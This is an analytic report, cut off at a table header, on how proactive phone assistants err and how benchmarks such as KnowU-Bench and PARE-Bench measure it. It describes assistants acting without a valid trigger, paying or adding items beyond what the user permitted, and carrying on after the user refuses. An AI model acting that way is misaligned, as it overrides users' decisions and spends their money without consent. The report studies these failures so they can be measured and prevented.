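# How proactive phone assistants fail: missed triggers, unwarranted intervention and ignoring a refusal

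## What a proactive phone assistant has to decide

A proactive phone assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can start a task or offer to do one without being asked. It works from the time, the user's location, what is on the screen and a record of what the user has done before. Most assistants are reactive, meaning they wait for an instruction. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate texts that they have run out of soap. A proactive assistant adds soap to the list on its own, while a reactive one waits until the user asks.

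Unprompted help is appealing because people do not always know what needs doing, and spelling out a request takes effort. It also risks false alarms, interruptions, loss of privacy and irreversible actions. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), therefore focuses on how the system decides, under uncertainty, when to take the initiative. It rejects the idea that a more proactive assistant is simply one that acts more often.

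One definition of a proactive intervention has four conditions. The system must introduce something that the user's current instruction does not already contain, such as a new task, a moment to act or a question. It must have a real alternative, which can be staying silent. It must choose based on its estimate of the user's aims, the surroundings and the consequences. And it must aim at a benefit that the user endorses or at progress on a shared task. An alarm clock does not meet this definition, even though it goes off by itself, because the user set the time beforehand and the clock makes no choice. An assistant does meet it if it switches off the alarm on a Friday night because it has inferred from past weeks that the user always does so.

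Two consumer products brought this kind of behaviour to a wide public in autumn 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for iOS, Android and the web. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent makes suggestions unprompted, can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. At the end of that month, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone; in late October, OpenAI began a trial in which a dot texts its user updates unprompted. On 2 December, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had lowered the minimum subscription price for access to Dots from $100 to $20 a month.

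Muse and Dots run in the cloud, and their users can reach them by phone. Other assistants operate the phone itself, tapping and typing on its screen as a person would. Both kinds have to decide whether to act before they decide how.

### From a circumstance to an action

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, April 2026), a test for phone assistants, sorts the failures of a proactive assistant into three kinds of wrong decision and one kind of failed execution. In one example, the user arrives at the office in the morning, and the assistant may order a coffee, ask whether to order one, or stay silent. Suppose this user has a coffee delivered on most workdays and allows the assistant to place an order once she has confirmed it.

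The assistant first has to notice that something has happened. A phone produces a constant stream of notifications, locations and screens, and most of the time nothing in it requires the assistant's help. Her arrival at 8:50 is one change of location among many.

It then has to judge whether the arrival calls for help. A *trigger* is a circumstance that makes unrequested help appropriate for this user at this moment. Walking into an office becomes a trigger only through a *routine*, a recurring habit expressed as a rule linking a circumstance to an action, such as ordering a coffee on arriving at work on a weekday. If the assistant does nothing when a valid trigger is present, the failure is a *missed trigger*. The assistant may have failed to detect the arrival, or detected it and wrongly judged that it didn't call for help. The user can't tell which, because in both cases she gets no coffee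 and no offer.

The opposite error is an *unwarranted intervention*, in which the assistant acts without a valid trigger. If the user had ordered coffee at work only once, three weeks ago and for a visitor, her arrival at work would not be a reason to order another. Ordering it would be a mistake even if the assistant placed the order smoothly.

The assistant then has to decide what to do. Tang and colleagues distinguish four options: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can turn down. Acting means using tools, committing money or changing something outside the conversation. The assistant's *intervention depth* is how far it goes on its own, from preparing material, through suggesting, to carrying out the action.

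The right depth of intervention depends on more than how likely the user is to need something. Suppose the assistant is fairly sure that the user wants coffee. If it is wrong, an offer makes her glance at the phone, but a completed order makes her pay for the coffee. If the assistant stays silent, it can look again five minutes later, and Tang and colleagues include that possibility in the value of silence. Asking interrupts the user, and a question is useful as information only if some answer would change what the assistant does next.

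An unwarranted intervention can also happen at this step, even when the trigger is valid. The user has agreed to let the assistant place orders that she confirms. If the assistant pays without checking, or adds a pastry, it does more than the trigger and her permission support. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a record that changes only when the user verifiably gives consent, changes its scope or withdraws it. On that view, a month of morning coffees is evidence that she likes coffee but doesn't authorize the assistant to spend her money. Chen and colleagues use a less strict test, in which an established routine can justify taking some actions without asking the user.

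If the assistant asks, it has to obey the answer. Suppose it offers to place an order and the user says she doesn't want one today. Her reply is a *refusal*, an explicit no to something the assistant has proposed or might do. If the assistant places the order anyway, it commits a *refusal violation*, which means continuing with a matter after a refusal that covers it. A better understanding of her habits would not have prevented this, because her routine hasn't changed and the assistant overrode her answer.

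If the user accepts, the assistant then begins the task itself. Suppose it opens the delivery app, a pop-up covers the menu, and it taps around the screen until it runs out of permitted steps. This is an *execution failure*, in which the assistant decides correctly but fails to complete the task on the screen. If the user had let it order without asking, the outcome would look just like a missed trigger, and only a record of the run would distinguish the two.

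### The design of KnowU-Bench

KnowU-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University, Apple and Tencent built it to run on an emulated phone, a software copy of an Android device with 23 apps, including ones for shopping, food delivery, mail, messages and maps. Every task starts from the same saved state of the phone, and the test software sets the clock when the time of day matters, so that all assistants start under the same conditions. At each step, the assistant receives a screenshot and responds with one action from a short list that includes tapping, typing, scrolling, going back, asking the user a question and declaring the task finished.

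The benchmark has 192 tasks. In 42 of them, the user gives a complete instruction. These test how well an assistant operates the phone when it doesn't have to make judgements about the user. In another 86, the request is vague ("order lunch for me today"), and a correct result depends on the user's tastes. The other 64 are proactive tasks, in which the user requests nothing.

The tasks are based on four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Chen and colleagues wrote two sets of data for each user, with help from a language model, and gave each set to a different party.

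The profile, which the assistant never sees, explicitly describes the user's identity, places, devices, habits, preferences, priorities and contacts. The habits are the user's routines, written as rules: save power when the battery runs low, open the relevant document before a meeting, turn off the weekend alarm, clear out old screenshots.

The assistant sees a behaviour log, a list of dated entries that each give a place and something the user did there. In the researcher's log, the user unlocks the phone at 8:31 on 1 January and browses two websites that list new research papers. Similar entries follow at 8:35 the next day, at 8:25 the day after and at 8:33 on 8 January. The assistant has to infer from these entries the habit that the profile states in one line. The standard version of the log makes this harder by adding roughly a quarter more entries that are unrelated to the user's habits,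 such as accidental taps, advertisements and scam messages.

In a proactive KnowU-Bench task, the assistant receives the log, the current time and place, the state of the phone, and a standing instruction to review this material and choose one of three strategies: ask the user first and proceed only after confirmation, carry out the task directly in the background, or return to monitoring. The user has asked for nothing, but the assistant still knows from the instruction that a decision is due, so KnowU-Bench tests judging and choosing better than it tests noticing. On a real phone, the assistant would have to pick the moment out of a whole day. Tang and colleagues recommend that evaluations cover a complete stream of such moments, including the many when the assistant should do nothing.

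A *user simulator* answers the assistant's questions, and it replies only when asked. It is a language model, GPT-4o in the published experiments, that plays the user based on the hidden profile and the current situation. In proactive tasks, its reply explicitly accepts or rejects the assistant's proposal, and the assistant must then proceed or hold back accordingly. An assistant that never asks is therefore never tested on whether it obeys a refusal.

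### Why the right answer depends on the user

Chen and colleagues run each of 16 proactive situations with all four users, which makes 64 tasks. The correct decision in the same situation may differ between users because their routines differ. For example, the researcher's profile includes the rule that he disables his 7:30 alarm on Friday nights, so Friday night is a trigger for the assistant. If a user's profile has no such rule, the assistant should do nothing, because switching off the alarm might make that person miss an appointment.

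Under this arrangement, no fixed rule works for every user. A model that has learned that people generally like to sleep in at weekends will be right about some users and wrong about others. The clock and the screen don't show which users are which, so the assistant has to read the log.

The arrangement also makes the test checkable, since the profile specifies whether a routine exists. But Chen and colleagues had a language model generate the logs from the profiles and then reviewed them by hand, so each log contains traces of habits that somebody had already put into words. Real habits are less clearly defined, and a person who does something every Friday may still prefer to do it herself. A good result on KnowU-Bench is evidence that an assistant can infer a routine from the logs and act in keeping with it, but results from four invented people cannot show whether actual users would welcome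 the help.

### What earlier tests left out

Tests of phone assistants before 2026 mostly measured whether the assistant could carry out a clear instruction. The first proactive benchmarks tested whether it could predict what the user might want, and many tested nothing further. Chen and colleagues give several examples. In ProactiveMobile, a model predicts suitable actions from the context. In PIRA-Bench, it recommends likely intentions, and in FingerTip 20K, it suggests tasks based on long-term records of phone use. In tests of this kind, the model names an intention and an evaluator compares it with a reference answer. No user is there to accept or refuse, so these tests don't measure what the assistant does after a refusal.

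Chen and colleagues slightly overstate this gap by applying it to all earlier work. PARE, an environment that Nathani and colleagues released some days before KnowU-Bench, already has a simulated user who moves through the apps screen by screen and accepts or rejects the assistant's proposals. That user is instructed to be strict and to reject vague proposals. But the assistant in PARE has two parts. One part observes, and can read information, wait, or send the user a proposal. The other can change things on the phone, and takes over only after the user accepts. After a rejection, the assistant goes back to observing.

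This is sensible engineering, and a manufacturer might well prefer it to relying on the model's restraint. But the software makes the assistant ask every time and stops it from carrying out a plan the user has just rejected, so the test doesn't show how the assistant would choose between asking and acting directly, or whether it would act against a refusal. At worst, the assistant can propose the plan again, which lowers the share of proposals the user accepts, one of the two quantities that Nathani and colleagues want an assistant to maximise.

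In KnowU-Bench the same assistant chooses both questions and taps from one list of actions, and it can still tap anything after a refusal. The model itself therefore has to decide when to ask for consent and when to hold back, and a run can fail in ways that PARE's design rules out. Chen and colleagues sort the failed proactive runs into four groups: "unwarranted intervention", "false passivity" (a missed trigger), "post-rejection violation" (a refusal violation) and "GUI navigation failure" (an execution failure in which the assistant gets stuck on the graphical user interface). They also report separate rates for stepping in when help is due (Act), keeping quiet when it is not (Silent) and stopping after a refusal (Stop).

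## What counts as a valid trigger

Whoever scores a run must first decide whether the situation contained a valid trigger, because missed triggers and unwarranted interventions both depend on it. If they get this wrong, they will count a sensible silence as a failure or a needless offer as a success.

A trigger is valid, and unrequested help appropriate, only if three conditions hold. The phone shows a *cue*, an observable event or state relevant to the matter. The user has a *need* that the help would serve. Helping now would still be useful enough to justify disturbing the user. Permission to act limits what the assistant may do about a valid trigger, but it cannot turn an ordinary event into one.

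### Cue, need, moment and permission

A cue alone is little evidence that someone wants help, since two people can walk into the same office and only one of them want coffee. Even an expected cue may not be enough. *APM-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that watch continuous video from the wearer's viewpoint, includes reminders that depend on a condition. The assistant may speak only once it can observe that the condition holds, not just because the reminder exists.

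*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses "trigger" in a weaker sense. Its "activation trigger" is whatever prompts an assistant to look for useful work, which may be a user's request, an outside event or a review that the assistant starts itself. Such a trigger is only a cue, because the search may turn up nothing worth doing.

Some needs matter more than others. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types. A dependency is a missing prerequisite for something the user will do later, as when a passport has expired before a trip. A blockage stops something the user is already doing, and a risk is a bad outcome that has not happened yet. An opportunity is an optional benefit whose loss does no harm. The morning coffee is an opportunity, so it is less clear that an assistant has failed if it doesn't mention it.

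*FLUID* (2026), which covers assistants that watch a person carry out a task and guide them through it, allows for borderline cases by labelling each possible intervention necessary, optional or excluded. An intervention is necessary when there is an error or the person is stuck. Many remarks about a step that went well are optional, so neither making them nor staying silent counts as a mistake. KnowU-Bench has no optional category. Its Act and Silent rates require every case to be classed as one where the assistant should step in or one where it should not, even when the need is borderline.

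An assistant can identify a real need and still raise it at the wrong time. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that people often turned down help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the assistant did the work during their inactive hours, even if the result needed correcting. A refusal at a busy moment therefore does not show that the user had no need.

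The right time to intervene is usually a window rather than a single moment. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a study of assistants in group chats, participants marked the ideal turns for a contribution and the earliest and latest acceptable ones. The models tended to speak too early. *FLUID* also gives each proactive intervention a window, and labellers may not use later events to claim that the assistant had enough evidence at a given moment. It excludes interventions that depend on knowledge the assistant could not have obtained. The definition of a missed trigger should include the same restriction, because an assistant cannot respond to a need that left no trace on the phone.

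The right moment to intervene depends partly on information the device never receives, such as where the user is in their own reasoning. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people worked with an assistant called SpotMe and judged its timing by that standard. One felt pressure when it responded to a half-formed thought, while another wanted it to think further ahead. Even so, 13 of the 16 rated it well for generally stepping in at appropriate moments, so a favourable average can include moments that were plainly wrong for somebody.

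Once a trigger occurs, the user's permissions determine what the assistant may do. Pei and colleagues describe an assistant that sees a trip in the calendar and checks which supplies the user still lacks. Missing supplies can justify a reminder without permitting a purchase. Permission affects whether the trigger itself is valid only when the user has forbidden even offers of help on a subject. No unrequested help on that subject is then appropriate, so an assistant that stays silent has not missed a trigger.

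### Routines, labellers and lists of accepted answers

A test needs some substitute for the user's judgement of whether a trigger was valid. Chen and colleagues use the routine written in the hidden profile, which in effect treats a habit as a need. For instance, the researcher's profile says that he sends the dean a progress summary every Friday. If the dean tells him to skip a week, the rule still treats that Friday as a valid trigger, even though he doesn't need to send a summary. A need with no habit behind it, such as a visa for a first trip abroad, matches no rule, so the test counts staying silent as correct.

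Even when a trigger is written down, people may disagree about whether it is valid. A language model wrote the 400 scenarios in *HALO*, and all of them passed automatic checks. Two reviewers then checked whether the events in each scenario supported the need, the timing, the evidence and the feasibility of help. In 165 scenarios, one reviewer approved and the other did not.

An older method is to have people accept or reject offers of help. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it for ProactiveBench, which first appeared in 2024 and covers activity on computers. Monitoring software recorded real keyboard and mouse input, web pages and other activity. A language model turned the recordings into short descriptions of events, which also served as patterns for synthetic events. To label an event, the team had nine language models propose tasks and kept five of the proposals.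 Three labellers accepted or rejected each proposal by majority vote, and rejected them all if the events implied no task. If they accepted at least one, the user counted as needing help at that moment.

Under this scheme, something counts as a need only if a model proposed it and the labellers agreed. The team kept only the five proposals most similar in meaning to one another, which narrowed the range further. The labellers were computer science students reading a trace of events, so they could judge whether help looked sensible but not whether the user would have wanted it.

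One of the experiments also shows how much acceptance depends on what the assistant offers. When GPT-4o proposed one task at a time, 51.85% of its proposals were false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell to 36.44% when it could propose up to three tasks and only one had to be acceptable. The users' situations were the same in both runs, but the model had more chances to propose an acceptable task in the second.

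To score models automatically, Lu and colleagues trained a language model as a judge that predicts whether a person would accept a proposal. They used 1,640 labelled entries for training and another 120 for testing. Training raised the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of true acceptances it found with the share of its predicted acceptances that were right, from 58.46% to 91.80%. The judge agreed with the labellers least often on missed triggers, where the assistant stayed silent although the user needed help. Agreement there was 80%. When scored by this judge, most models offered help nearly every time it was needed and very often when it was not, and the best F1 score for an assistant was 66.47%.

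Pei and colleagues later trained two such judges on experts' verdicts, but the models matched the experts in only 55% and 56% of 400 cases. The experts had accepted about 55% of all responses in the dataset, so a judge that accepted everything would have done about as well. The experts also judged the scope of the help and the evidence for it, which makes their verdicts harder to predict. Even so, 120 entries are weak support for relying on a trained judge outside the setting it was trained in.

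A written routine and a single reference answer both have trouble with situations that call for more than one kind of help. *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts one to three answers per situation. Its test has 3,660 cases in 14 areas of phone use. The model receives the user's profile, the state of the device, outside conditions such as the weather, and the user's recent actions, and must answer with a sequence of functions from a pool of 63. In one example, the user is nearly home on a day above 35 °C, has complained online about the heat and usually sets the air conditioner to 23 °C, so the assistant offers to switch it on in advance.

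Six language models supplied 30 candidate intentions for each case, and another model grouped them and kept the three with the most support. Three annotators then checked each case, and at least two had to agree. A correct but unusual intention that came up only once in 30 was probably dropped before an annotator saw it. Three of the six models also took the test. This overlap might have favoured them, although the best of the three, o1, succeeded in only 15.71% of cases.

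The more serious weakness is that the false trigger rate reported by Kong and colleagues mixes unneeded help with help that the phone could not deliver. The rate covers cases where the correct answer is to do nothing, and measures how often the model acts anyway. Among the commercial models, it ranged from 11.87% for o1 to 73.61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But doing nothing is correct both when the user needs nothing and when none of the 63 functions can meet the need. A model that detects a real need but selects an unsuitable function is therefore counted as having acted without a trigger.

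### PARE-Bench and the simulated user

Nathani and colleagues let a simulated user decide whether a trigger is valid. Their set of tests, PARE-Bench, is built on the PARE environment and has 143 scenarios involving apps such as messages, email, calendars, shopping and taxis. A language model drafted the scenarios and the researchers checked each one. GPT-5-mini plays the user and receives a goal, such as putting a meeting with Alice in the calendar after an email about it. The assistant has to infer the goal from notifications and the user's actions. A run lasts at most ten turns.

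Seven models took the test four times each. Four were large commercial models, and three were small ones that might run on the phone itself.

| Model | Turns with an offer | Offers accepted | Offers ignored at first | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 17.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 18.3% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 15.1% | 35.1% |
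| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 29.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 74.7% | 3.0% |

Claude made the fewest offers and had the most accepted. GPT-5 made offers more than twice as often as Claude. Gemma offered help only slightly more often than Claude, but the user accepted just 17.6% of its offers, so making few offers is not a sign of good judgement. Gemma also took the fewest read-only actions before offering help, with 8.8 per scenario compared with Claude's 20.2.

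Another experiment added up to six irrelevant notifications a minute, and the rates of offers and acceptances stayed about the same for every model. Results for a single scenario varied considerably between runs. Claude completed 60.8% of scenarios at least once in four attempts, but only 18.2% in all four.

Besides accepting or rejecting an offer, the simulated user can ignore it and look for more information. This can happen because the assistant and the user see different things. When an email arrives, the assistant receives the full text, while the user sees a shortened notification, as on a real phone. If the assistant immediately offers to schedule a meeting mentioned in the email, the user may open the email before deciding. Nathani and colleagues interpret this response as a sign that the offer came too early, since a user who had already read the email would have been more likely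 to accept at once.

That reading fits Claude better than Gemma. The run reached its ten-turn limit before the user answered 65.6% of Claude's ignored offers and 79.5% of Gemma's. Of the ignored offers she did eventually answer, she accepted about 87% of Claude's and about half of Gemma's. Claude's offers seem to have been mostly right but too early, while many of Gemma's would have been wrong at any time.

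Acceptance also depends heavily on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the simulated user accepted 79.8% of Claude's offers when played by GPT-5-mini and 49.5% when played by Claude. Claude has the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user, but the order below it changes, and with Qwen as the user Gemini 3 Flash completes more scenarios than Claude. These results don't fully support Nathani and colleagues' conclusion that the order of the assistants stays the same whichever model plays the user. The rates can be used to compare assistants under one simulated user, but they are poor estimates of how many triggers were valid.

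It's hard to tell in which direction they err. The simulated user's strict instructions should make it accept less often than real people would, but simulated users are generally too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes them as uniformly polite, creating an "easy mode" for the systems under test. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of human ones. The fault varies by model. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT simulator adjusted its objections to the assistant's stance far less than real people did, while another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer. None of these comparisons involved unrequested offers.

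### Hard cases

A text message arrives from an unknown number: "Hi, this is Bob, my new number." For a user who routinely saves new numbers, this is a trigger to update the contact. The developer in KnowU-Bench has no such habit, and Chen and colleagues hold that nothing justifies an intervention for him. The definition also rules out saving the number unasked, because the cue matches somebody else's routine. It is less clear that offering to save it would be wrong, since the developer might want Bob's number despite having no such habit, and reading the question would take only a glance.

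Suppose a user opens a shopping app every night at eleven and is trying to stop. Her log shows a regular routine, and a rule in the KnowU-Bench format would link the hour to the app. An assistant that opened the app for her would satisfy the rule but make it harder for her to stop. The cue is present, but the trigger is not valid because she has no need that this help would serve. The assistant cannot tell this from the log, which would contain the same entries if she enjoyed the habit. A designer could record her wish to stop in the hidden profile, but the assistant cannot see that profile. Unless she has mentioned the wish somewhere on the phone, the evidence supports at most asking her once.

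A trigger can be valid even if the user hasn't noticed the need. If her passport expires before a trip in her calendar, the assistant has a valid trigger because she wants to travel, the evidence is on her phone, and there is still time to renew. The test is whether she would want the help if she saw the evidence the assistant has.

Tests differ in how well they can detect this case. A written routine won't include it. PARE-Bench instructs its simulated user to accept an offer that correctly identifies what she is trying to do and to reject anything she isn't sure about, which favours needs she already has in mind. If the offer includes her passport's expiry date, the user can at least check it, and it is sensible for her to ignore the offer and look at her passport.

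The last case is an offer that the user accepts only out of politeness, or because agreeing is less trouble than refusing. She had no need, so the trigger was not valid, but any method that relies on acceptance would count it as valid. Direct evidence on polite acceptance of proactive offers is lacking. The nearest comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which people wrote social media posts with a model that suggested text. Most did not accept suggestions blindly, and about one in four accepted none, but acceptance out of convenience contributed to the difference in the opinions that participants wrote down. If people accept a model's wording of their own views because it is easier, some will also let an assistant order a coffee they did not particularly want. The user's later actions are better evidence than her answer, such as whether she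 keeps the appointment that the assistant made, rewrites the draft or cancels the order a minute later.

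## Missed triggers: doing nothing when help was due

Chen and colleagues' example of a missed trigger involves the grandmother in KnowU-Bench, who usually opens the browser at about 8:10 in the morning to check the day's weather in Beijing. In the example run, it is 8:10 and she is at home. The assistant could open the forecast or offer to do so, but it does nothing.

An assistant also misses the trigger if it helps too late, for example by offering the forecast at noon, after the user has gone out. A failure doesn't count as a missed trigger if the assistant decides to help in time but can't complete the task on the screen. In one KnowU-Bench run, the assistant worked out that the user deletes screenshots older than 30 days on Tuesday afternoons, but it got lost among previews and pop-ups in the gallery and deleted none of them.

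*ProEvent* (2026), a test for assistants that follow ongoing chats, measures missed triggers as a rate:

missed need rate = (moments when help was due and the assistant did nothing) ÷ (all moments when help was due)

Calculating this rate requires a complete list of the moments when help was due. The rate counts only cases where the assistant did nothing. If the assistant opened a shopping app at 8:10, the rate would not rise, even though the grandmother would still have no forecast. A tester therefore has to check separately whether the help matched the need.

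Missed triggers made up 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed proactive runs in KnowU-Bench, or four of 20 failed runs based on the published success rates. Claude stepped in when it should have in 70.8% of cases, the highest rate among the models compared. Four runs are too few to show why assistants miss triggers.

### Four causes of the same silence

The grandmother's assistant may have failed to act for one of four reasons, each of which needs a different fix. It may not have detected the cue, or it may have detected the cue but not inferred her routine from the log. It may also have recognised the need but rated it too weak to act on, or it may have been unable to carry out the task.

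Perception is the easiest to check, because the software can record everything the model receives. In KnowU-Bench the instruction states the time and place, so the assistant did receive the time, 8:10. It could more easily overlook a cue that appears only on the screen, such as a low battery symbol. A tester can repeat the run with that cue written out. If the assistant then helps, it probably failed to read the cue on the screen in the first run.

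Some designs use a gate to decide whether to wake the main model, which adds another point where a cue can be missed. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) tested such a design on the 3,660 phone situations in ProactiveMobile and recorded the gate's decisions. In 689 cases, or 41.8% of all errors, the gate opened but the main model recommended nothing, although the reference answer called for help. Wrong recommendations made up another 45.6%, so at most 12.6% of errors can be due to the gate wrongly staying shut. At least three in four of this system's misses therefore happened after the gate had opened.

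If the cue did arrive, the next possible cause is that the assistant didn't identify the user's routine. To check, the tester can add one sentence to the assistant's instructions, saying that this user checks the Beijing weather every morning after eight, and change nothing else. If the assistant now acts, it had failed to extract the habit from the log.

Chen and colleagues ran a looser experiment of this kind, giving three small models either the whole log or only the entries a search had picked out. With irrelevant entries removed from the logs, the search raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 13.6% to 20.4% but lowered UI-Venus-1.5-8B's from 15.6% to 13.7%. How a model receives the log may therefore affect its success, and the effect may differ between models. But these rates combine proactive tasks with vague requests. All three models also did slightly better when the full log contained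 irrelevant entries than when it didn't, which is hard to explain except by chance, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

A tester can check whether the assistant recognised the need and dismissed it by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act. A remark that the user often checks the weather now, but that nothing seems urgent, would be good evidence. It wouldn't be conclusive, because written reasoning can omit what actually determined the model's choice. The tester can also tell the assistant to make offers on weaker evidence and run the same morning with all four users. If the assistant now offers the forecast to the grandmother but not to users without her routine, it had recognised the need but required too much evidence before making an offer. If it offers the forecast to everyone, the instruction has only made it offer help more often.

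Incapacity is the simplest cause to test for, by asking the assistant outright to look up the weather in Beijing. If it can't, its silence at 8:10 isn't evidence about its judgement. Models vary widely in their ability to carry out KnowU-Bench's explicit instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94.4% of the easier ones and 70.8% of the harder ones, so incapacity is an unlikely reason for it to skip a weather check. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 72.2% and 4.2%, so some of its silences may well be due to incapacity.

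### Tests of unstated needs outside the phone

The most detailed evidence on these causes comes from tests that don't involve phones. *AutoBuddy* (2026), which places agents in a simulated workplace, counted 907 tasks that the agents should have found but never opened. Of these, 732 fell on days when the agent had found other tasks for the same simulated worker, so most misses came from agents that were finding work but overlooked a particular task.

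*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) examines the search more closely. Its test, PROBE, also uses office material. Each of its 1,000 cases gives a model about 80 invented emails, calendar entries and documents, totalling roughly 107,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). These contain one problem that matters to the user, such as an overdue document. The model must select the documents that reveal the problem, say what it is, and choose from about 25 actions the one that resolves it.

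The best models of the time, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40% on the final step. Newer models have replaced both, so the kinds of error are more useful now than the score. Models mostly failed to find out what was wrong, and seldom chose the wrong kind of action to fix it. When they misidentified the problem, they had the root cause wrong in 73.8% of cases on average. When they identified it correctly, only about a tenth of the remaining action errors came from choosing the wrong action. The rest were errors in details, such as a missing recipient.

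Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong root cause can still mean either that the model never found the evidence or that it misread it. The search scores help distinguish the two. GPT-5 retrieved 59% of the relevant documents and Claude Opus 4.1 retrieved 41%, so their answers missed much of the evidence. But GPT-4.1-mini retrieved only 20% and named the problem as well as GPT-5 did, presumably by guessing from general knowledge of the user's job, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model detected the cue.

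Models in PROBE are also told that there is a problem to find, so PROBE measures how they overlook problems but doesn't test whether they would decide to speak up.

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) studied needs that a user implies in a text conversation. A chat model always replies, so a miss here is a reply that leaves out the help the user needed. In one dialogue, a user who has spent several turns preparing an event signs off by saying that the documents are final and the car gets loaded tomorrow. One model wishes her a safe drive, while another advises her to pack in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

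The test has 198 dialogues with 624 trigger points, which are turns where the reply is scored on whether it meets an unstated need. A language model wrote the scoring rule for each trigger point before it received any reply, and the 16 models under test received only the conversation. Early trigger points require the tested model to infer something from one detail, and middle ones require it to combine several. At the final ones, the user has said the task is finished, but the model can still offer something useful based on what she said earlier. These are the closest to a phone assistant's situation because no request is outstanding.

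Models did worst on the trigger points at the end. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the early trigger points but only 17.0% of the final ones. GPT-5.5 did best on the final ones, passing 37.2%, while 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. In a sample of 1,079 failures at this stage, 44% were generic closing remarks and 45% repeated what the model had already delivered.

Forgetting does not explain this, because for 15 of the 16 models the pass rate did not fall when the user had mentioned the relevant detail longer ago. General ability does not explain it well either. Kimi-K2.6 roughly matches GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics tests but passed only 7.4% of the trigger points at the end.

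Harfi and colleagues conclude that models leave these needs unmet by habit and could do better. Their main evidence is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote its closing replies after seeing the scoring rules. Human raters preferred the new replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This shows the model can write the helpful reply. But the scoring rules point to the unmet need, so the experiment can't show whether the model had failed to detect it or had detected it but treated the conversation as over. Telling the model to look for unstated needs, without hinting at what they are, would better distinguish between these explanations.

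The exact scores also depend on which model is the judge. With GPT-5.4 writing and applying the scoring rules, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 percentage points in the final stage. On a subset of dialogues, the lead was 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. The final stage was the hardest for every model with all three judges.

### The robot study and its paired traps

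Testers have more information when a system records a score for how strong the reasons to step in were. *ProAct* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a humanoid robot that talks with people in a laboratory. Roughly every four seconds, a language model scores the situation from 1 to 5 on five possible reasons to step in, such as a change in the scene or the user's emotional state. The robot steps in if any score reaches 4.

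The team recorded 30 scenes in which help was due and replayed each one three times, which produced 1,800 of these four-second cycles. The system missed a need in 52 of them. In 32 of those, the cue was present but no score reached 4. In another 16, the memory had lost or distorted something the robot had observed earlier. This cause falls between failing to perceive a cue and failing to infer what it means, and the robot is prone to it because it compresses each part of its memory into a single sentence. In the other four, the model produced a faulty output.

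On this evidence, the system usually did nothing because it rated the need as too weak. But a low score doesn't prove that the model detected the cue. The model works from images of 320 by 180 pixels, and a gesture too small to make out would also score low.

The 52 cycles are only 2.9% of the total, but in most cycles the robot has no reason to do anything. It detected the need in 80% of the 90 scene replays and missed it in the other 18. A phone assistant that checks every few minutes for something to do would look similarly good if its maker reported misses per check.

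Zhang and colleagues also made ten traps, each by changing one circumstance of a scene so that the robot should stay silent. In one scene the user gets up to leave without her bag, and in its trap she gets up to fetch water. A robot shows that it can tell the two apart only if it speaks in the first and stays silent in the second. Silence in both doesn't show restraint, because the robot also lets her forget the bag.

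The robot stepped in during 25 of 30 replays of scenes where help was due, and stayed quiet in 20 of 30 replays of the matching trap scenes, where it wasn't. It was right in all six replays involving a meeting, whether the meeting was due or had been cancelled. It did much worse when the person was silent, speaking up in two of three replays when she needed encouragement and also in two of three when she was only thinking.

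GPT-5.1, which received the same recordings and decided directly whether to step in, detected only half of the needs, and 60% of its interventions were due. These figures imply that it stepped in on all 30 trap replays. A system can thus miss many triggers and still intrude often, so making it intervene more readily would not necessarily reduce the misses. The evidence is limited to ten pairs of scenes in one laboratory, with a single decision in each.

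### Silence that is really incapacity

Tests of phone assistants provide the clearest evidence that inability can look like caution. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the PhoneSafety test from 700 risky moments in real Android sessions, across more than 130 Chinese apps. The test doesn't cover unprompted help, because the user has already asked for something in each case. For example, a user asks for a song and the app demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to check with the user, and the unsafe one is to subscribe. The assistant may also tap somewhere irrelevant, which avoids spending money without showing any judgement.

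The results for four of the eight models show why the difference matters. "No harm" is the total of safe and useless actions, which is what a test that only checked for damage would count.

| Model | No harm | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action |
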